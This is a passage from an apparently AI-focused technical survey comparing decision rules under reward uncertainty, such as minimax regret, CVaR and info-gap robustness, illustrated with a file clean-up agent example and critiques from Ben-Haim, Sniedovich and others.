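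Leaving out the intended goal is worse. Without H3 on the list, both rules lead the agent to prune, as averaging does, and if the user cared about records the return is −6. The rules guard only against bad outcomes under the goals somebody thought to list. Averaging has the same limitation, but nobody would describe an averaging agent as safe in the worst case, and people may trust an agent described that way more than its list of goals justifies.

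Neither rule's pick depends on how likely each listed goal is. If new evidence cut the probability of H3 from 10% to one in a million, both picks would stay the same until someone removed H3 from the list, and then both would switch to pruning. Deciding whether to remove a goal requires a threshold for what counts as possible, which brings back a rough form of probability.

Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner must set n adjustable quantities, such as the capacities of n power lines, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer under fairly mild conditions, however many the planner included. They conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Their theorem doesn't cover a short list of separate actions, but in the shared drive example, deleting the H2 column similarly changes neither the worst-case pick nor the minimax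 regret pick.

### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, whose axioms support averaging, suggested minimax regret without endorsing it, as Regan and Boutilier note. The definition has three steps.

1. The regret of policy π under hypothesis i is Rᵢ(π) = max_π′ Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π).
2. The largest regret of π is MR(π) = max_i Rᵢ(π).
3. The agent picks the policy with the smallest MR(π). Call that smallest value δ.

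For the shared drive, the regrets are:

| Action | H1 | H2 | H3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | 0 | 6 | 23 | 23 |
| Prune | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Archive | 5 | 1 | 1 | **5** |
| Report | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The rule guarantees that, whichever hypothesis on the list is the intended one, no other policy would have returned more than δ above the agent's choice. For archiving, δ is 5, while the averaging agent prunes and can fall 9 short of the best policy. Because the bound is relative to the best available policy, an agent can have no regret and still cause a disaster if every action turns out badly under some goal.

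Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis raises the best return by the same amount and leaves every regret unchanged, so minimax regret needs no separate baseline. Costs that the agent can't influence, such as the hydrogen bill, cancel out in the same way. Minimax regret also prevents one hypothesis with low returns from determining the choice because of a tiny difference, which is roughly what happens when the worst-case agent reports instead of archiving.

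Anderson and Zachary compared the rules' average costs by drawing random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. The worst-case rule averaged 0.343 and minimax regret averaged 0.329. An agent that used the probabilities would average 0.325, the lowest possible average. So in this toy setting, minimax regret avoids about four fifths of the extra cost that the worst-case rule incurs by ignoring the probabilities.

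The hypotheses can also represent the views of people who disagree. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year. The discount rate determines how much future costs count today, and economists disagree about it partly on ethical grounds. For each of the 42 combinations, they computed the best path for cutting emissions, then looked for the path whose largest regret was smallest. Under every set of cost assumptions they tried, that path was one designed for a 2% rate. They suggest that people with incompatible values might accept such a policy because it limits how far the outcome can fall short by anyone's standards.

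Though the argument is appealing, the low rate is probably due partly to the scale of the regrets. In their model, never cutting emissions reduces discounted future output by 42% at a 1% rate and by 0.79% at a 5% rate. People who favour low rates therefore have much larger regrets, which gives them more influence on the result. Using the rule means accepting this weighting, and whether it is fair is an ethical question.

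### Finding the policy

Minimax regret is easy to compute when the list of reward functions is short and the agent may randomize. The agent finds the best return under each hypothesis, then solves one linear program that minimizes δ. The computation is harder when rewards vary over a continuous range, where the designers know only that each of, say, 50 numbers lies between two bounds. Checking the corners of the range is enough, but there are 2⁵⁰ of them.

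Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by adding hypotheses only as they become relevant, a method known as constraint generation:

1. The *master problem* finds the policy with the smallest largest regret over a short working list of reward functions.
2. The *subproblem* searches the full range for the reward function under which that policy falls furthest short.
3. If the shortfall exceeds what the master problem allowed for, the new reward function joins the list and the process repeats. If it doesn't, the policy is optimal.

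In the shared drive example, the working list starts with only H1, and the agent chooses among the four actions without randomizing. The master problem gives purging, with a regret of 0. The subproblem finds that purging has a regret of 23 under H3, so H3 is added to the list. The master problem now gives archiving, with a regret of 5. Archiving has no higher regret under any hypothesis, so the search ends without adding H2. The search also identifies H1 as the source of the remaining regret, which is a clue about what to ask the user.

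The master problem is about as easy as ordinary planning. The subproblem needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, and Regan and Boutilier could solve it exactly only for small problems. Dropping the yes-or-no requirement made the subproblem far faster to solve, with average errors well under 10% on random problems. But the relaxed version gives only a lower bound on the minimax regret, so it no longer guarantees a limit on how far the policy can fall short. The worst-case rule takes less computation, since it needs only two linear programs.

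Another approach starts from the *nondominated* policies, those that are best for at least one reward function in the range. The rival policy that causes the largest regret always belongs to this group. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) found that a small part of the group gives close approximations. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they say the full group is usually too large to be much help, and their method adds and drops policies as the user answers questions. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, list the group faster by dividing the range into regions, one for each nondominated policy, and stepping from each region to its neighbours. Their running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, which can be enormous.

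No fast algorithm is likely to solve every case of the problem. Oh and Kim cite a 2009 proof that it is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain, so an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove hardness even for a finite list of candidates, when these can differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards and the agent cannot randomize or use memory. Their proof turns a logic puzzle (3-SAT) into a planning problem that has a policy with zero regret exactly when the puzzle has a solution. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds hardness results for cases where the uncertainty about each action's effects is independent of the rest.

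Lutz and colleagues studied how much it helps to prepare several policies and choose among them once the facts are known. Across their test problems, most of the benefit came from the second policy, which often cut the regret to nearly zero. The shared drive example is similar. If the agent prepares both purging and archiving, and somebody can tell it the user's goal before it acts, its largest regret falls from 5 to 1.

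### Options the agent never picks

The best return under each hypothesis depends on which actions are available, so adding or removing an action can change which one minimax regret selects. Suppose a clean-up tool offers a fifth action, which merges all versions of each working file into one clean copy and discards everything else. It returns 4 under H1, 15 under H2 and −30 under H3. The agent won't pick it, since its largest regret is 33. But it raises the best return under H2 from 6 to 15, which increases archiving's largest regret from 5 to 10. Pruning's largest regret stays at 9, so the agent switches from archiving to pruning.

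This has some merit, because if 15 points really were available under H2, archiving does forgo more than it seemed to. But it is still hard to see why an action the agent rightly refuses to take should make it more willing to delete files.

Anderson and Zachary prove that the effect is general. Any option that is the single best one under some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if a suitable option is added. Purging is the single best action under H1. Suppose the agent can also wipe the whole disk, with returns of 40, −30 and −30. The largest regrets are then 30 for purging, 32 for pruning, 35 for archiving, 37 for reporting and 36 for wiping, so the agent purges. Anderson and Zachary worry about firms that submit sham projects to steer a planner. Whoever writes an agent's list of tools could steer the agent in the same way. Measuring regret against the median option instead of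 the best one would prevent this particular manipulation.

Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts, limit this weakness. Under them, adding an option that is never strictly the best cannot change the choice between the existing ones. The reformatting option that disrupted both kinds of normalization only ties with purging under H1, so the minimax regret agent would still archive. The worst-case rule avoids the problem entirely because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, its ranking of two actions does not depend on which other actions are available.

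Because regret depends on the menu, comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle of preferences. Take three plans with returns of (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) under three hypotheses. The first plan can fall 3 short of the second, but the second can fall only 2 short of the first, so the agent prefers the second. For the same reason, it prefers the third to the second and the first to the third. If it compares the plans two at a time, its final choice depends on the order.

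Bundling decisions can also change the choice under both rules. In another example from Anderson and Zachary, a planner considers two identical, independent projects. In one scenario, each project costs 3 if it goes ahead and nothing if it is held back. In the other, each costs 4 if it is held back and nothing if it goes ahead. Both projects go ahead if the planner judges them separately, but only one does if the planner judges them together, because going ahead with one limits the total cost to 4, while going ahead with both can cost up to 6. An agent that cleans two drives might therefore treat them differently depending on whether it receives one request or two.

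These oddities can't all be fixed while keeping the spirit of the rule. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that rank options by a continuous function of their regrets and never reward extra regret. They prove that if changing a third option never affects how such a rule ranks two others, the rule amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. The proof uses the fact that changing a third option can shift the regrets of the other two under one scenario by the same amount. Only ranking by a weighted sum of regrets ensures that such shifts never reverse the order. A designer who wants consistent choices across menus must therefore return to averaging or give up on regret.

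### Units and coin flips

Minimax regret does not depend on where each hypothesis puts its zero point, but it does depend on the units. Multiplying the H3 returns by ten raises archiving's largest regret from 5 to 10 while reporting's stays at 7, so the agent switches from archiving to reporting. Under the worst-case rule, the same change makes the agent switch from reporting to archiving, because the H3 returns for archiving and reporting become 20 and 30 and are no longer the lowest in their rows. Raising the stakes of a lost record therefore makes the minimax-regret agent more timid and the worst-case agent less timid. Both rules still require different goals to be put on one scale.

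Randomizing can lower the largest expected regret. If the agent prunes with probability p and otherwise archives, its expected regret is 5 − 3p under H1 and 1 + 8p under H3. Both are about 3.9 at p = 4/11, and no other mixture of the four actions gives a lower maximum. The same mixture would also maximize expected value for an averaging agent that gave H1 a probability of 8/11, H3 a probability of 3/11, and H2 none. So the rule still implies something like a prior, but one chosen by an imaginary adversary rather than based on evidence.

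Splitting people between treatments makes sense when a planner treats many of them. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) considers two treatments whose effects are only partly known. If giving everyone treatment A has a largest regret of z, and giving everyone treatment B has a largest regret of 1 − z, the best split has a largest regret of z(1 − z). The example is Utah's sentencing of young offenders, where confining all of them has a largest regret of 0.45 and confining none has a largest regret of 0.55. Splitting would reduce this to about 0.25.

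The argument is much weaker for a single shared drive. The agent has a 4/11 (36%) chance of deleting the files outright, and if it does so when H3 is the intended goal, its regret is 9, well above the 5 that archiving guarantees. The lower figure is an average over random choices. When the damage is permanent and the user has one drive, the guarantee from always archiving seems worth more than a lower average.

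### Between the worst case and the average

Unlikely hypotheses can easily change what both rules choose, while averaging can give a disaster very little weight if it is unlikely enough. *CVaR* (conditional value at risk) is a compromise. It is the average return over the worst outcomes that make up a given share of the probability. For pruning, the worst 40% consists of a return of −6 with probability 0.1 under H3 and a return of 6 with probability 0.3 under H2, so the average is (0.1 × −6 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.4 = 3.0.

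| Action | Worst 10% | Worst 40% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | −20 | −5.0 | 4.0 |
| Prune | −6 | 3.0 | **6.0** |
| Archive | 2 | **4.25** | 4.7 |
| Report | **3** | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At 10% the agent reports, as it does under the worst-case rule. At 40% it archives, and over the whole distribution it prunes. It switches from reporting to archiving at 15%, and from archiving to pruning at about 57%, so a designer who wants it to archive doesn't have to choose the share very precisely.

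CVaR is equivalent to the expected value under the worst probabilities an adversary could choose within a limit. With a share of 40%, the adversary can multiply each hypothesis's probability by at most 2.5 (1/0.4), so H3 can count for up to 0.25 instead of 0.1. Anderson and Zachary propose a similar method, in which planners who distrust exact probabilities choose a few core scenarios, attach extreme variants to each, and limit how probable the variants can be. Letting the adversary choose any probabilities gives the ordinary worst-case rule, and allowing only one set of probabilities gives averaging.

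Another compromise trades performance under a best guess against performance in the worst case. Xu and Mannor compute all the efficient trade-offs when only the rewards are uncertain, and leave the choice among them to the designer. On the shared drive, with H1 as the best guess, all four actions are efficient, so the method rules none of them out. In *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) maximize a weighted sum of the average and a measure of the bad outcomes. With equal weights on the average and the worst 10%, archiving scores 3.35 on the shared drive and reporting scores 3.0, so the agent archives.

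Ruan and colleagues measure the bad outcomes with value at risk (VaR), the return that the policy will reach or exceed with a given probability. VaR takes no account of how bad the outcomes below that return are. With a cutoff at the worst 20%, pruning scores 6 and the agent prunes, whether losing the records takes away 6 points or 6,000. CVaR at 20% favors archiving, which scores 3.5, over pruning, which scores 0. Ruan and colleagues prefer VaR because it is easier to estimate when extreme rewards are fairly common and data are scarce. In their simulations, agents comparing two actions on 1,000 sampled rewards identified the better one more often with VaR. That is a fair reason to use it in finance or logistics, but it is less persuasive for an agent that can delete files, because the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate also matters most there.

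CVaR still needs probabilities, so it does not avoid the problem of deep uncertainty. For any share below 100%, its choice can also depend on the baseline. Adding 10 to every H3 return changes the choice at 10% from reporting to archiving, as it did under the worst-case rule. Applying CVaR to regrets instead of returns removes this dependence, and the agent then archives at 10% with or without the added constant.

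## Theory: info-gap robustness around a best guess

An agent can also start from a single best guess about the goal and look for an action that tolerates large errors in that guess. This is the idea behind info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book. The agent needs no probabilities, but someone has to tell it what return counts as good enough.

### Growing sets and a required level

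The method has five steps.

1. Choose a best guess û for whatever is uncertain.
2. Surround the guess with a family of nested sets U(α), one for each α ≥ 0. At α = 0 the set contains only û, and each larger α gives a set that contains all the smaller ones. Ben-Haim calls α the *horizon of uncertainty*.
3. Set a required level r_c, the lowest return that counts as good enough.
4. For each policy π, find the largest horizon at which every possibility in the set still returns at least r_c. This is the policy's info-gap robustness:

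α̂(π, r_c) = max { α : min over u in U(α) of V(π, u) ≥ r_c }.

5. Pick the policy with the largest α̂. A policy that misses the required level even if the guess is right gets a robustness of zero.

The counterpart for good surprises is *opportuneness*. Given a windfall level r_w, higher than the agent expects, it is the smallest error that would make the windfall possible:

β̂(π, r_w) = min { α : max over u in U(α) of V(π, u) ≥ r_w }.

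A low β̂ is good, because the guess has to be only slightly wrong for the windfall to come within reach.

Info-gap analysis doesn't require specifying how wrong the best guess could be. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) presents this as its main advantage over worst-case methods, which depend on knowing how extreme things can get, which is usually what people know least reliably.

In the shared drive example, suppose the best guess is that H1 (free as much space as possible) is certainly the goal. Let α be the share of the weight that moves from H1 to whichever other hypothesis is worst for the action. The guaranteed returns are then 10 − 30α for purging, 8 − 14α for pruning, 5 − 3α for archiving and 3 for reporting. If the agent requires a return of at least 4, purging meets the requirement for α up to 0.2, pruning up to about 0.29 and archiving up to about 0.33. Reporting never meets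 it. The agent archives because archiving still meets the requirement under the largest shift in weight.

| Robustness | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 | **0.10** |
| Prune | 0.36 | 0.29 | **0.14** | 0.07 |
| Archive | 0.67 | **0.33** | never | never |
| Report | **1.00** | never | never | never |

Robustness falls from left to right in each row, because a higher required return leaves less room for error. It reaches zero when the required return equals the predicted one, as it does for purging at 10 under H1. The ranking also changes as the required return rises. Purging has the highest predicted return but loses 30 points per unit of error, while archiving starts at 5 and loses only 3. The agent switches from reporting to archiving when the required return is just above 3, to pruning at about 4.2 and to purging at 6.25.

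### How a demanding level brings back purging

The right-hand column is the worrying one for safety, because raising the required level from 4 to 7 makes the agent purge instead of archive, even though its evidence about the goal is the same. Above level 8, only purging qualifies, so the agent behaves as it would under the most-likely rule. A manager who sets an ambitious quota for freed space could unintentionally make the agent purge.

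The robustness score at least gives some warning. A designer could forbid any action whose robustness is below 0.25, say, and have the agent ask the user when no action passes. The agent would still archive at level 4, but would ask at levels 6 and 7. However, Ben-Haim (2010), answering common questions about the theory, treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgement, so the mathematics doesn't help the designer choose 0.25.

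A real conservation decision has the same structure. In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) compared three ways to save the Sumatran rhino. They assigned probabilities to four causes of decline and estimated the chance that a population would survive 30 years under each combination of cause and option. With their best guesses, captive breeding had the highest expected chance of survival at 0.195, compared with 0.14 for a new reserve and 0.095 for moving the animals. They then let all the probabilities and survival estimates be wrong by up to the same fraction. Once the allowed error exceeded about 15%, the reserve had the best guaranteed result.

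At a required survival chance of 0.07, the reserve was the most robust option, tolerating errors of about 34%. At 0.12, captive breeding was again recommended, but with little robustness. Above 0.2, no option qualified, and Regan and colleagues suggest lowering the requirement or looking for other options. A 1987 analysis had favoured captive breeding, but when conservationists tried it, numbers didn't grow, and catching the animals substantially harmed at least some wild populations. The 2005 figures were subjective and illustrative, so they don't show that an info-gap analysis would have predicted this.

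The best guess matters as much as the level. Suppose the agent starts from the full posterior (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) instead of from H1 alone, and a share α of the total weight can move to any hypothesis. The guaranteed returns become 4.0 − 24α for purging, 6.0 − 12α for pruning, 4.7 − 2.7α for archiving and 3 for the fourth action. The agent then archives at levels between 3 and about 4.3 and prunes at levels from there up to 6. It never purges, and no action meets a level above 6. At demanding levels the agent favours the action that is best under its guess, so a guess that discards H3 is much more dangerous than one that keeps it at 10%.

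The method also has the baseline problem, because the required level is an absolute number. With H1 as the guess and a required level of 7, adding 10 to every H3 return makes the agent prune instead of purge. Putting the requirement on regret would remove the dependence on the baseline but keep the trade-off. The agent archives if it accepts a regret of up to 5, and purges if it accepts no more than 1.

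Opportuneness seems a poor guide for an agent that can delete files. If H1 is the best guess, there is no windfall to find, because no action does better under another goal. If H2 (keep files that people are using) is the best guess, purging can yield a windfall of 8 once 80% of the weight moves to H1, while pruning can do so only once all of it moves, so an agent looking for that windfall would purge. Ben-Haim notes that designers mostly focus on robustness because they are, rightly, risk averse.

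### When robustness tracks the chance of success

A robustness of 0.33 is not a probability, but Ben-Haim has proved several *proxy theorems*, which give conditions under which the more robust of two actions is also more likely to reach the required level. When these conditions hold, an agent can maximize its chance of success without knowing any probabilities.

The easiest version to follow is in Ben-Haim (2020), *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*. Each option has an estimated value v and a typical error σ, and its robustness is

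(v − r_c) / σ,

the number of typical errors between the estimate and the required level. Suppose that dividing each option's error by its own σ gives the same distribution for every option, as it does when all the errors are normal and each σ is correct. Then the more robust option has the higher probability of success. For example, an option with v = 10 and σ = 5 is less likely to reach 4 than one with v = 8 and σ = 2, because it is only 1.2 typical errors above the line instead of 2. If 7 is required, the order reverses. The agent doesn't need to know which distribution the errors follow, but it does need the right σ for each option.

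Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011) gives a more general theorem. It applies when the return depends on one uncertain number and always moves in the same direction as that number grows. Given some continuity conditions, robustness and probability of success rank two actions in the same order if and only if the nested sets and the true probability distribution are *coherent*. Roughly, if switching actions changes the distribution of the uncertain number, the sets have to change in a way that compensates. If neither depends on the action, they are automatically coherent.

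The reason is simple when only two goals are possible. The uncertain number is then the correct weight on H3, with the rest on H1. At level 4, pruning succeeds for weights up to 0.29 and archiving for weights up to 0.33. Archiving therefore succeeds wherever pruning does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the distribution of the weight.

This argument fails with three goals. At a required level of 4.5, purging has a robustness of 0.18 and archiving 0.17. But if the posterior weights are correct, purging averages only 4.0, while archiving averages 4.7 and meets the requirement. If we consider the user's actual goal instead of an average, purging reaches 4.5 only under H1, which has a probability of 0.6, while archiving reaches it under H1 or H2, which have a combined probability of 0.9. Archiving tolerates any amount of weight on H2, but purging tolerates slightly more weight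 on H3 than archiving does if H2 has none. Each action succeeds in some cases where the other fails, so the ranking by robustness need not match the ranking by probability. Ben-Haim gives the same explanation for why the proxy property can fail in general.

The property also usually fails for two-sided targets, as his 2008 paper shows for a central bank that wants to keep an economic variable within a band. A policy that makes overshooting less likely tends to make undershooting more likely. An instruction to free at least 50 gigabytes but delete no more than 100 would have the same problem. The 2020 lecture notes state a version of the theorem for any loss function of a single uncertain number, which seems too strong. An action that fails in a narrow band near the guess and works everywhere else has low robustness, but it may be far more likely to succeed than one that works only near the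 guess.

Coherence is also hard to check in practice, because checking it takes some knowledge of the distribution, which the agent lacks. Ben-Haim suggests that competition selects for coherence, because animals and firms whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often, whether or not they know why. That may be a plausible account of foraging, but selection needs many trials and some failures, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a contract can't try again. Ben-Haim (2012) claims only that robust decisions are "sometimes" good probabilistic bets.

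### Sniedovich's objections

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been the theory's most persistent critic. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the robustness formula is a simple case of maximin, which Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. In the maximin version, the agent chooses a policy and a horizon α together. The pair scores α if the policy reaches the required level and 0 if it doesn't. An adversary then picks the possibility in U(α) that gives the lowest score. The highest score the agent can guarantee is the info-gap robustness.

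Sniedovich also identifies the formula with the *radius of stability*, a measure from around 1960 of how far a system can move from a given point before it stops behaving acceptably. When the ecologists Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended info-gap, Sniedovich (2014) replied in *Response to Burgman and Regan* that the theory filled no gap, since tools for the same problem had existed for decades.

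Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as a maximin agent with a suitably chosen horizon. He replies that the two agents start from different information and can make different choices. Suppose the agent on the shared drive believes that up to 30% of the weight could be misplaced. At that horizon, purging guarantees a return of 1, pruning 3.8, archiving 4.1 and reporting 3, so a maximin agent archives. A robust satisficer that needs a return of 6 chooses pruning, because pruning might return 6 and archiving never could.

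This shows that the rules differ in practice, but it gives little support for info-gap as a safety rule. The robust satisficer can't guarantee its requirement, so it accepts a worse outcome if things go wrong. If its requirement were 7, it would purge. Ben-Haim's reasoning fits a forager that starves below some threshold, because every shortfall is equally fatal. With someone's files, missing the target by 27 points is much worse than missing it by 1.

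For AI, the objection that the method is local matters more than who invented the formula. Writing for ecologists in *Fooled by local robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) argues that searching around a single best guess is unsuitable when the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which are likely. If the guess is poor, an action can look robust near it and do badly across most of the range. A companion note in *Risk Analysis* (2012) makes the same argument.

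In his 2010 answers, Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, because the sets usually expand without limit. He accepts that changing the best guess will usually change the decision, but says the method doesn't assume the guess is right, since it measures how wrong the guess can be before the action stops being acceptable.

Both points are true, but most of the objection remains. The sets may be unlimited, but the agent stops searching at the first failure, so nothing farther out affects an action's score. This is reasonable if small errors are more likely than large ones. A 2009 report for Britain's Environment Agency, which Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), says the method makes this assumption, which it finds paradoxical under severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim says that his sets involve no assumption about likelihood. But without one, it is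 hard to see why an agent should care more about possibilities close to its guess than about those far away. How to measure distance is also a choice. A climate-policy brief that Sniedovich reviews calls it ad hoc, and says much of the art may lie in picking a suitable model.

How much the guess matters depends partly on the required level. At level 4, an agent archives if its best guess is H1 or H2, and no action qualifies if the guess is H3. At level 7, it purges if the guess is H1, and no action qualifies if the guess is H2 or H3. A modest requirement therefore reduces the damage from a bad guess, although it doesn't answer Sniedovich's objection. Another response is to search the whole range of possibilities, as in robust decision making. *Robust climate policies under uncertainty*, by Hall, Lempert and colleagues, compares that method with info-gap on a climate problem.

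### Fixing a target instead of a set

Researchers in operations research have since built a different version of robust satisficing that avoids some of these problems. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from an observed probability distribution and an acceptable target τ. They don't specify how far the true distribution might be from the observed one. Instead, they choose the solution with the lowest *fragility*, which is the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

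expected return under P ≥ τ − k × (distance from P to the observed distribution)

for every distribution P. A solution qualifies only if it meets the target under the observed distribution. Beyond that, k limits how quickly its result can fall below the target as the truth moves away. In tests on investment portfolios and on stocking a supply network, this improved performance on new data.

The formula matters in the shared-drive example. If H1 is the reference and distance is the share of weight moved away from it, the ratio of shortfall to distance is worst when all the weight has moved. An action's fragility is therefore the target minus its lowest return, or zero if that difference is negative. With a target of 7, purging has a fragility of 27 and pruning has 13, so the agent prunes.

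| Required level | Largest info-gap robustness | Lowest fragility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | report | report |
| 4 | archive | archive |
| 5 | prune | archive |
| 7 | purge | prune |
| 9 | purge | purge |

In this example, minimizing fragility amounts to applying the worst-case rule to the actions that are good enough under H1. The size of a failure now counts, and so do possibilities far from the guess, which partly answers the complaint about locality. The agent still isn't protected against an extreme target, because above level 8 only purging qualifies, so it purges.

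Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, extended the idea to an agent that has to learn the reward function from the noisy results of its actions. Their algorithm, RoBOS, keeps a statistical model of the reward, estimates each action's fragility using the upper end of the model's error bars, and tries the action with the lowest estimate. They proved that, for common models, its total shortfall against the best robust satisficing choice grows more slowly than the number of rounds, however far the true conditions depart from the expected ones. The total shortfall against the target itself has no such guarantee, because it also grows with the size of the departures.

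Saday and colleagues compared RoBOS with a method that prepares for the worst distribution within a fixed distance. In a synthetic problem, the fixed-distance method found the satisfactory action when given the exact distance, but chose an unsatisfactory one when the distance was three times too large or too small. They also simulated insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes who misjudged how much carbohydrate they had eaten. The target was blood glucose within 10 mg/dl of the ideal. The fixed-distance method could do better than RoBOS when given the exact size of the shift, but did worse when the estimate was too high or too low. So a target helps most when people know what result they need but not how wrong their model is. Insulin dosing is a favourable case because doctors already work with safe ranges for blood glucose.

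Choosing a target is harder when the goal is in doubt. Saday and colleagues suggest setting it at a percentage of the best expected return under the reference distribution, and they used about 65% in their synthetic test. With this rule, an overconfident guess raises the target as well as hiding the danger. If the agent treats H1 as certain, the target is 65% of 10, or 6.5, and the info-gap agent purges while the fragility agent prunes. If the reference is the posterior, the target is 65% of 6.0, or 3.9, and the info-gap agent archives.

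Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of uncertainty about the world. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025) cover errors in a prediction model's estimates. They set the target relative to what an optimizer would expect if it trusted the predictions, as their preprint *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022) explains. Ma, Long and Lu (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, study a seller who doesn't know how buyers value a product and wants to limit the worst shortfall from a revenue target.

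### Info-gap and reward hypotheses

No study appears to have applied info-gap robustness to an AI system's reward hypotheses. The rhino analysis is probably the nearest precedent, since it allows for errors in the values of outcomes as well as in their probabilities. *Accounting for parametric uncertainty in Markov decision processes* (Schapaugh and Tyre, 2013) applies info-gap to whole policies in the kind of model that AI planners use, but it treats the outcomes of actions as uncertain and the rewards as known.

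One of Ben-Haim's examples suggests that the benefits of info-gap may not carry over automatically. In his 2020 lecture notes, a person chooses between two lotteries with known probabilities but uncertain utilities, and the chosen lottery must be better than the other by a required margin. Errors in the utilities can shrink that margin equally fast whichever lottery the person picks. The more robust choice is then always the lottery with the higher expected utility at the best guess, which the person would also have chosen by ignoring the uncertainty. An agent that compared its options this way would gain no caution from info-gap. In the shared-drive example, the robust choice does differ from the best-guess choice, because the requirement applies to the return itself and the actions' returns fall at very different rates when H1 is wrong.

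## Philosophical arguments for and against settling for good enough

Info-gap theory finds the action that reaches a required level most robustly, but it doesn't justify settling for that level. In *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), the psychologist Barry Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso argue for settling, and propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice when nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to what might happen.

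Their main example is a student choosing between colleges. The usual advice is to list what matters, weight each item by importance, score every college and add up the results. But the scores and weights are both guesses. She may love field biology at seventeen but not at twenty, and she can't predict whether she will get on with her roommate. She is much like a system with several reward hypotheses, except that she is uncertain about her own future goals.

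Schwartz and colleagues argue that inventing probabilities here makes the calculation unreliable and possibly self-deceptive. The student can still ask what would be good enough, and which college would remain so under the widest range of conditions. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them and still be good enough. If Brown also has strong programmes in music and molecular biology, it would still suit her after more changes of mind. She can make this comparison without judging how likely any of those changes are.

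Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s for people with limited time and brainpower. In his view, an ideal reasoner would still maximize. Schwartz and colleagues make the stronger claim that the world doesn't contain the missing information, so no amount of processing power would supply it. If they are right, the argument applies to an AI system however capable it becomes.

They add that robustness can matter even when probabilities are available. The estimated scores of the best few options are often too close to rank reliably, yet some of those options would hold up much better than others if things went wrong. This is probably the least controversial part of their case, because it uses robustness only to break ties.

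The college comparison is easy because Brown would still be good enough after any change that Swarthmore could withstand, and after some that it couldn't. Suppose instead that Brown could lose more biologists and still be good enough, but Swarthmore suited a wider range of interests. The student would then have to decide which kind of change to worry about, and she would probably need some idea of how likely each one is.

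Critics also doubt that robustness requires giving up optimizing. Sniedovich argues in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* that if robustness matters, it belongs in the model that the planner optimizes. Schwartz and colleagues reply that the enlarged model also rests on estimates that may be wrong, so the planner should satisfice when using that model too. They deny that this leads to an infinite regress, because the planner builds the best model available, checks once how much error it can tolerate, and stops. That seems workable, though it relies on the planner's judgement about what is and isn't known.

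### Does robustness hide a probability?

Mogensen and Thorstad examine the version of robust satisficing used in robust decision making, a planning method that tests options across many simulated futures. They set aside uncertainty about values, so applying their arguments to reward hypotheses requires further justification.

As they reconstruct it, robustness is appealing because a policy that is best under a planner's best-guess probabilities can be catastrophic under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. They compare the admissible probability distributions to a committee and object to rules that let one or two members decide, such as maximizing the lowest expected value, which depends only on the most pessimistic member. A robust policy should satisfy more of the committee.

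But what counts as "more" depends on how the range is measured. In the shared drive example, the designers might know only that the probability of H3 (never lose a record that has no other copy) is between 0 and 0.4, and that H1 is twice as likely as H2. Pruning then has the highest average over 56% of that range and archiving over 44%. If the designers measure the same range in odds, from 0 to 2/3, archiving has the highest average over 56% and pruning over 44%.

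Choosing a scale looks very much like choosing probabilities for the committee's members. If so, an objection from Savage applies. An agent that gives each candidate probability a weight can multiply and add to get a single probability. Spreading the weight evenly from 0 to 0.4, for example, gives H3 a probability of 0.2, which the agent could use to calculate expected values. Mogensen and Thorstad trace robust satisficing to a rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, which explicitly treats every probability assignment as equally likely.

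Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the defence that the committee need not contain a member who is right. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, hold that incomplete evidence calls for imprecise beliefs, so the correct response is the whole set of probability distributions. The size of a group within the set would then measure breadth of support, not the chance that one of its members is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is. Planners often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The defence also fails when the set contains possible futures instead of probability distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

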